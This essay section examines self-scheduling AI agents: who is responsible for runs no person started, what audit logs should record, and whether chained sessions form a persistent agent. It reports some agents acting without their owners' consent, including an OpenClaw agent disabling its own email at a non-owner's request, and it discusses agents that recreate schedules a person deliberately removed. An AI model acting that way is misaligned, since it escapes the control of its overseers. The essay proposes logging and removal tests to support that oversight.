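The Act lists screening job applicants among its high-risk uses, while a tool that watches software tests is unlikely to be high-risk. If a screening agent had a long chain of runs that nobody asked for, that would be a reason to oversee it more closely.

### Who started it and who answers for it

Several of these rules hold a person responsible for a run whether or not she started it. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, "You are responsible for all activity occurring under your Account", including the actions Claude takes. OpenAI notes that a scheduled task can use up a plan's allowance even when it posts no update. ChatGPT's automatic weekly finance update fails the request test, but its runs could still count against the user's allowance.

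A serious objection to recording that no person started a run is that it gives the owner an excuse when her agent does damage. She can point to the log and say the agent did it by itself. She might even benefit from long chains of scheduled runs, since each step takes the run further from anything she asked for. On this view, the log should record every run as the owner's own act.

Responsibility for a run shouldn't depend on who started it, so recording that the agent started a run doesn't excuse the owner. She chose to install the agent, gave it her credentials and could have limited how many generations of runs it scheduled. Because she allowed long chains, she is no less responsible for a run with a higher generation number. Recording every run as started by her would make the record false where the difference matters. A website would treat a search the agent ran at midnight as her visit,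 and a software vendor would treat an unattended bot as attended. An investigator would find her name on a decision she didn't learn of until the next morning.

Whether the programmer is to blame for the forum search is a separate question from whether she pays for it, and it seems right to base blame on whether she could have expected the search. If she could not have, she may deserve little blame and still owe the bill. She could have expected something of the kind if she had switched off every limit on scheduling.

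The objection is harder to answer when several people are involved. Shapira and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that disabled its own email setup at the request of someone who wasn't its owner, without the owner's knowledge or consent. That action passes the request and presence tests if they are applied to the person who asked, and fails both if they are applied to the owner. The researchers list others who might be at fault, including the developers who gave the agent unrestricted access and the company that trained the model, but don't choose among them.

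For scheduled runs, a reasonable rule is that outsiders should hold the owner responsible first, because they can usually identify her. She can then try to recover the cost from whoever gave the instruction, or from the vendor if a product rule created the trigger. To do that, she needs a log of who gave the instruction.

### What the log should keep

A log with a single actor field can't separately record the user, the agent and whoever scheduled the run. In its catalogue of security controls, NIST asks for audit records that establish the "identity of any individuals, subjects, or objects/entities associated with the event", which allows a record to name more than one. Access tokens that record both the user and the agent still don't show who scheduled the run.

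If the log records the facts about how a run started, a reader can apply whichever test a rule uses, including one written later. A field such as "started by a person: yes" would record only the answer under one test, and the rules change. OpenAI rewrote its robots.txt rule in December 2025, and Anthropic announced and then paused a new billing line in 2026. The entries below assume that the programmer approved one later check when she made her request.

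| Field | Nine o'clock run | Midnight run |
|---|---|---|
| Last human instruction | The programmer, 17:00 the day before: "watch this change until the tests pass" | The same message |
| Generation number | 2 | 3 |
| Creator of the trigger | The agent, during the 18:10 check | The agent, during the nine o'clock run |
| Approver | The programmer, at 17:01, for one later check before noon | None |
| What started the run | The scheduler | The scheduler |
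| Person active at the start | No | No |
| Account charged | The programmer's | The programmer's |

The first four fields are enough for the cause and request tests and provide most of the evidence for the foresight test. The next two show whether a person was present, and the last shows who pays. A GDPR question also requires a record of who made the decision and what that person looked at, which should be kept with the result.

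The log should record what started a run in its own field, because people sometimes start scheduled work by hand. Shapira and colleagues found that most apparently autonomous actions in their study still involved a person, for instance one who restarted a failed job or told an agent to check its email. If an operator clicks "Run now" on the midnight job, a person has started the run, but the agent still wrote the job's instructions. Only resetting the generation number to 0 would hide the agent's role, so the log should also keep the trigger's own number and creator.

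Copied jobs can lose their history in a similar way. OpenAI's Compliance API, which gives large customers records for audits, includes scheduled tasks but not the links for sharing them. Shared links also omit the name of the task's creator. An auditor might therefore find a colleague's copy and be unable to tell who wrote its instructions. When someone copies a task, the harness should record the original task and its creator.

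A website can't read the harness's log, so it can apply its own test only if the agent sends the relevant facts with its request. Lee and Becker propose a header, a line of information sent with each request, to show which company is behind a bot and how it will use the content. The same header could also show whether a schedule started the run and whether a person is waiting for the page.

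## Judging whether chained sessions amount to a persistent agent

A log that names the creator of every trigger still lists the nine o'clock run and the midnight search as separate entries. These records could describe a series of short jobs by the programmer's agent, or a single agent that has been working on her stuck tests since five o'clock the previous afternoon. The model kept nothing between runs, but the runs followed one aim for more than a day and could have done so for months with looser limits on scheduling.

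People draw conclusions about oversight from these readings. If the agent is only a stateless model that software calls now and then, limits on each run seem enough. If it is a persistent agent, somebody also has to watch what it remembers, how its aims change and what happens when someone turns it off.

### A function with a store and a clock

A run works like a function that takes two inputs and returns three results:

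(a, s′, w) = F(s, o)

A run can be written as F(s, o) = (a, s′, w), where F is the harness's program and the model together. The input s is the stored state that the run starts from, such as the conversation, notes and prompts. The input o is what the run observes, such as the test status and the time. The run returns an action a, a new state s′ and a waiting time w. The harness carries out a, saves s′ and starts another run after w. F keeps nothing between runs, so any information a run has about the past must be in s or o.

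The next run starts from s′, so its action can depend on what the previous run observed. Each later run's action can depend on what all the runs before it observed.

A scheduled agent can have memory even though its model has none, much like an electronic counter. The counter contains a circuit that adds one to a number and has no memory, because its output depends only on the number at its input. This circuit is connected to a register, which holds one number, and to a clock. At each tick, the register stores the circuit's output and feeds it back to the input, so the count goes up by one. In a scheduled agent, the model corresponds to the adding circuit, the saved text to the register and the scheduler to the clock.

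For any machine with memory, a stateless model F could behave the same way. Suppose the machine turns its memory m and an input into an output and a new memory. F can do the same if the harness includes m in its input and saves the new memory it returns. If both start with the same m and receive the same inputs, they match after one step, and so after any number of steps. (If chance plays a part, their probabilities match.) Nobody could tell from their behaviour which one keeps its memory inside. The model's statelessness therefore doesn't rule out that the whole system is a persistent agent.

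Memory can't show that a system is a persistent agent, since a counter has memory and nobody would call it an agent. Jin and colleagues call an agent long-lived if it follows an instruction or goal by acting now and then, over days or months, while the world around it changes. Their definition suits a benchmark, but it is broad. They allow solutions that are fixed programs and never call a language model, so a script that reports prices every hour could qualify.

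More depends on what s contains and where w comes from. The formula describes a cron job if w never changes, and a self-paced loop if the run chooses w. The aim can be part of s, where each run may rewrite it, or the harness can supply it again for every run. Most of the agents that Jin and colleagues tested lost their oldest history once the context passed 60,000 tokens, but the harness always kept the user's instruction.

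That precaution matters in a long chain. Suppose each run restates the aim in its own words and keeps the meaning 99% of the time. With a run every ten minutes, the chance that the aim survives a day is 0.99¹⁴⁴, or about 24%. A chain of runs therefore doesn't automatically keep one aim for months.

### Tools, agents and services

People argued about whether AI systems should be tools or agents long before language models could schedule anything. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, looked at the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on risks from advanced AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool uses its existing data to calculate which action would score best and shows the result to a person, while an agent makes the same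 calculation and then carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which ranks the routes and lets the driver decide.

Karnofsky's tool has two safeguards, a person who carries out the action and a fixed data set. Self-scheduling keeps only part of the first. The programmer's morning run only reads test results and reports them, so she decides what to do next, but the agent had already acted on its own when it set the trigger. Self-scheduling removes the second safeguard, because each run collects new data at a time that an earlier run chose.

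Karnofsky suggested gradually giving a tool more autonomy over data collection, dropping human review of each step once that step had proved reliable. He also thought a tool could go through rounds of self-improvement if the process ended after a set number. A read-only check with an expiry date and a cap on its generation number follows the same approach.

The institute replied that a tool is not much easier to make safe than an agent. If a plan is too complicated for a person to check, she has to trust it, and the system still has to choose which explanation to show her. The institute also pointed out that most software acts without asking. A car adjusts its fuel mix and a trading program places orders in microseconds, because asking a person wouldn't be worth the trouble. On this view, the safety of a tool depends on whether the person understands what she is approving. This is a serious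 problem for scheduled runs, because someone who approves a trigger can't see what its runs will find.

In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator described how tools turn into agents in ordinary work. The administrator would write a program to answer a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. The program often ended up as a daemon, running in the background. The administrator called this "a natural progression" but said that learning to do it safely had taken many errors, and that surprises still happened.

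In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern gives two reasons for expecting the same progression in AI, one of them economic. As the AI gets faster, the person becomes the slowest step, and speeding up the other steps helps less and less. Suppose the programmer's tests fail at 18:02, she restarts the agent at 9:00 the next morning, and it needs ten minutes to fix them. An infinitely fast model would save only those ten minutes, about 1% of the 15 hours between the failure and the fix. An agent that woke itself at 18:10 would finish by 18:20.

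Gwern's other reason is that a system that can act also learns better, because it can choose what data to collect and how long to work on it. An agent can always match a tool by doing nothing, provided it has learned when acting is useless. Current agents often haven't learned this about timing. In ReLiveGym, for example, extra wake-ups made their forecasts worse. The economic argument therefore seems stronger for scheduled agents, since self-scheduling removes the need for a person to start each run, even if someone still reads every result.

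In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described AI as a collection of services that perform tasks, including developing new services, rather than as one general agent. In his account, agents are one kind of product in this collection, and services with bounded goals can together cover a very wide range of work. He also argued that a system of services is not equivalent to a single agent maximizing one goal.

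Drexler's account relies on each task being bounded, but a chain of self-scheduled runs can be unbounded even when every run in it is bounded. A test check that takes two minutes is a bounded service, but if every check schedules the next one, the work never ends. The harness then has to bound the chain with an expiry date, a shared budget or a generation limit. He listed the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour as a subject for further study.

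### The case that the chain persists

Springdrift, which Brady ran for 23 days with one operator, carries its state, aim and timing forward without a person's help. It records its work in ten stores that the software adds to and, in normal operation, never overwrites. Before each run, a program gives the model a summary drawn from these stores, about 2,000 tokens by default, which includes the agent's identity, the time, pending and overdue jobs, and how well recent work has gone. The stores also hold planned tasks and larger goals, and the agent can schedule its own work sessions.

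On 29 March, Springdrift's operator emailed the agent, and its reply referred to a conversation they had had that morning in a web chat, though nobody had told it to connect the two. The system used seven different models during the deployment, so its continuity came from its memory stores and the surrounding software. "The agent" in Springdrift therefore has to mean the whole system, including its memory.

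A chain of runs linked by written notes resembles a man with severe amnesia who is restoring a boat. Every morning he reads his notebook, does the next step and writes down what should follow. His friends would say that one person had worked on the boat all year, and it would be odd to deny this just because the plan was on paper. The man also has a character that doesn't depend on the notebook. A chain of runs has something similar as long as nobody changes the model, because the parameters, and therefore the habits, are the same in every run.

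Saved text can also change a system's abilities. *Synergy* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose server keeps little state, so continuity comes from long-term memory, notes and an agenda. The agent also saves records of past work, scores how useful each one proved when reused, and adds the best matches to later prompts. In one test, it went through the same 500 programming tasks 15 times, and its success rate rose from 63.0% to a best of 82.6%. The gain came from the accumulated records, not from retraining the model, though some of it may reflect remembering particular tasks.

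These examples support the claim that a chain of runs can have a past that matters, but they are weaker evidence that it has aims of its own. Brady describes his evidence as illustrative. He picked five episodes from the 98 of 494 log entries that matched diagnostic keywords, and all of them involved the same agent and operator.

### The case that it doesn't

Every run starts from text that people can read and edit. If the programmer changes "watch these tests" to "summarize the news", the next run will summarize the news. A person who relies on notes to continue a project can't be redirected so easily, since he might remember the project or notice the strange handwriting. An operator can also turn off the scheduler, which is outside the model, and then there is no later run in which the agent could object. On this view, the file and the timer persist, but the agent exists only while a run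 is in progress.

Several agents can also share one chain's past. Nie and colleagues gave a new agent the records that earlier agents had built up on a benchmark of professional knowledge. It did better from the start in every field, with gains ranging from 22.1 points in law to 32.7 in healthcare. An operator could give the same records to ten new agents, so the records look more like a training manual than one agent's past.

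Each of these points has a good reply. People can read the stored text, but there may be too much of it. Springdrift wrote 24,035 entries to its activity log over 19 operating days, or about 1,265 a day. At ten seconds an entry, reading a day's entries would take about three and a half hours. Rewriting one prompt may leave the aim in a note, a heartbeat checklist or another trigger. Turning off the scheduler stops everything only if nothing else can start a run. In Springdrift, a separate program checks for email and passes new messages to the agent.

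Something can persist even if it is easy to change, stop or copy. A company can last for decades even though its owners could rewrite its charter or dissolve it at any time, and even though others could copy the charter.

The two sides partly mean different things by "persistent". Supporters of the label mean that the chain can continue if nobody intervenes, while critics mean that it need not continue once somebody tries to change or stop it. A forgotten cron job keeps running until someone deletes it, so it is persistent in the first sense but not the second. Arguing about the word is therefore unlikely to settle the disagreement.

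### Four separate checks

Nie and colleagues call an agent an "Agentic Citizen" only if it can collaborate in open networks, has a lasting identity and keeps improving after deployment. Judging each property separately is more useful to a builder than a single yes or no, because each one calls for a different safeguard.

| Check | How to test it | What a positive result calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Memory carries over | Clear the stored state and see whether the next run acts differently | Labels on stored text and a way to correct it |
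| The agent chooses the next wake | Count the runs that came from triggers the agent set | Limits on runs and spending |
| Aims grow beyond the request | Compare each run's purpose with the last human instruction | Approval for new purposes |
| Work continues after someone removes the schedule | Delete every trigger, leave the memory and watch | A stop that covers every route to a new run |

*A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026), a study of AI companions, shows how a system can have some of these properties without others. The researchers examined the code and prompts of 12 open-source companion and assistant projects, and interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own companions. They didn't run the software, so their findings about the projects concern design, not observed behaviour.

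The memory check has to test what later runs read, because a system can write a record that it never uses. One companion add-on, dylan-heartbeat, writes diary entries about the times it decided not to message the user, but Feng and colleagues found no code that gives those entries back to the model. In the formula, the next run doesn't receive the entries, although the earlier run wrote them to s′. Another companion, pulse, does read its records back. At each heartbeat, the model can explore, create something, contact the user or rest. If the model rests, the software still saves a short note about that for later heartbeats.

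A session's timing and its aim can also come from different sources. One participant set a schedule for waking her companion, and in one session it searched the website of a school she had once mentioned regretting not attending. She hadn't asked for the search, and it moved her. "Waking him up was programmed," she said, "but what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment."

Her account accurately describes the gap between a timer and a task, but it isn't evidence of a lasting aim. A sentence in the stored conversation and an open-ended prompt could produce one search after one wake-up. If the companion kept returning to the subject over many runs, especially after she had changed the prompt, that would be evidence of a lasting aim. The ten participants were also an unusual group, all women recruited from one social media platform, nine of whom described their agents as romantic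 partners.

Developers can write aims of this kind in advance. The companion app Miru treats a long silence as a reason to send a greeting. The assistant GAIA acts on its own only for explicit reminders and tasks it is tracking, not for intentions the user merely mentioned. A Miru user might think the app had begun to want contact, when a developer had written the reason for the greeting into the prompt. A growing aim is therefore one that neither the user nor the developer specified. Such aims may be uncommon, since the OpenClaw agents in Shapira and colleagues' study rarely scheduled work without being told to.

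In the removal check, an agent whose notes still say "check every ten minutes" may set the schedule up again at the next conversation simply because it is following its notes. The tester should tell the agent that a person removed the schedule on purpose, then start an unrelated conversation. If the agent recreates the job anyway, or continues the work through a background script, it is still pursuing the aim after a person decided to end it. As with other tests of timing, a few trials in which it does neither are weak evidence that it has dropped the aim.

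Limits in code are more reliable than limits in prompts. N.E.K.O, another companion, has code that pauses contact after the user says goodbye. GAIA's prompt has an instruction not to repeat offers the user has declined, which works only if the model complies. In the formula, a limit in the harness is part of F and applies to every run, but a limit in the agent's notes is part of s, so a later run can lose or rewrite it. One participant saw this difference when her agent changed files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection, and she then made its access read-only.

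### From a reminder to a personal agent

The table applies the four checks to different kinds of scheduled work. The last column is based on how each system is built, not on a removal test.

| Scheduled work | Memory carries over | Agent chooses the next wake | Aims beyond the request | If someone removes the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off reminder | No | No | No | Nothing happens |
| Fixed daily digest in a fresh session | No, unless it keeps a list of past items | No | No | The digest stops |
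| Claude Code self-paced loop | Yes | Yes, within an hour | Not by design | It stops, but the conversation remains |
| Springdrift | Yes | For some runs | Sometimes | Email can still start runs |
| Synergy | Yes | For some work | Yes, by design | Scheduled maintenance stops |

A reminder to push the release branch at three o'clock creates no chain of sessions to judge. It carries text to a later time, but no run changes anything for a later run.

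Duration alone is a poor sign of a persistent agent. The daily digest could run for ten years and still be a fixed service, because its instruction sets when it runs and each day's work is complete in itself. If the digest keeps a list of posts it has already sent, it passes the memory check in a small way, but deleting the list would only cause a few repeated posts the next morning.

The self-paced loop passes the first two checks, but its aim normally comes from the user's prompt, and the harness controls whether there is another run. If the user clears the pending wake-up, the agent does nothing until she writes again. But the conversation may still contain the original request, so the agent could restart the loop when she returns. It is reasonable to call the loop persistent while it is scheduled, but this doesn't imply that it would resist being stopped.

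Springdrift is harder to classify. On 15 March the agent noticed that its detailed activity records didn't match its daily totals. It compared them and saved a bug report, which led to a repair. Brady counts this among the things the agent did without explicit instruction. This is a small example of the agent pursuing a purpose beyond the request, though maintaining its own records is close to what its designer wanted. A similar diagnosis on 28 March, however, began when the operator asked how the agent was doing.

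Springdrift's software also restarts any part that crashes, so ending one process doesn't end the agent. This persistence comes from ordinary engineering and doesn't require the model to have any aim. To stop the system, an operator has to stop the program that does the restarting.

Brady places Springdrift between an assistant and an autonomous agent and calls it an "Artificial Retainer", after a solicitor kept on retainer. Springdrift remembers its client's affairs and raises matters unprompted, within a defined scope. It can refuse an instruction in its own field, but the client can insist, and the system logs the override. Such an agent persists in every ordinary sense while remaining under someone's authority. The deployment also showed how hard this arrangement is to calibrate when a faulty safety check blocked all of the agent's replies for several hours.

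When an entry in Synergy's agenda comes due, it starts an ordinary session with its own record. One entry periodically wakes a hidden internal agent called Anima, which reflects, organizes knowledge, plans and sometimes contacts others. No user has to request this, so Synergy is designed to pursue aims beyond users' requests. Nie and colleagues call its autonomy "scheduled, explicit, and bounded". That description is fair for someone who inspects the agenda, but agenda items can finish silently, and a user who only chats with Synergy might not know that Anima exists.

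By these checks, the programmer's chain was much like a self-paced loop until nine in the morning. The agent used saved text and chose some of the run times, but each run served her request to watch the tests. The midnight search of a support forum is the first step towards a wider purpose. To find out how far this has gone, she can delete every trigger at ten that morning, tell the agent she has done so, and ask it to work on something else. If a forum search still starts that night, the harness needs a stop that covers whatever started it.
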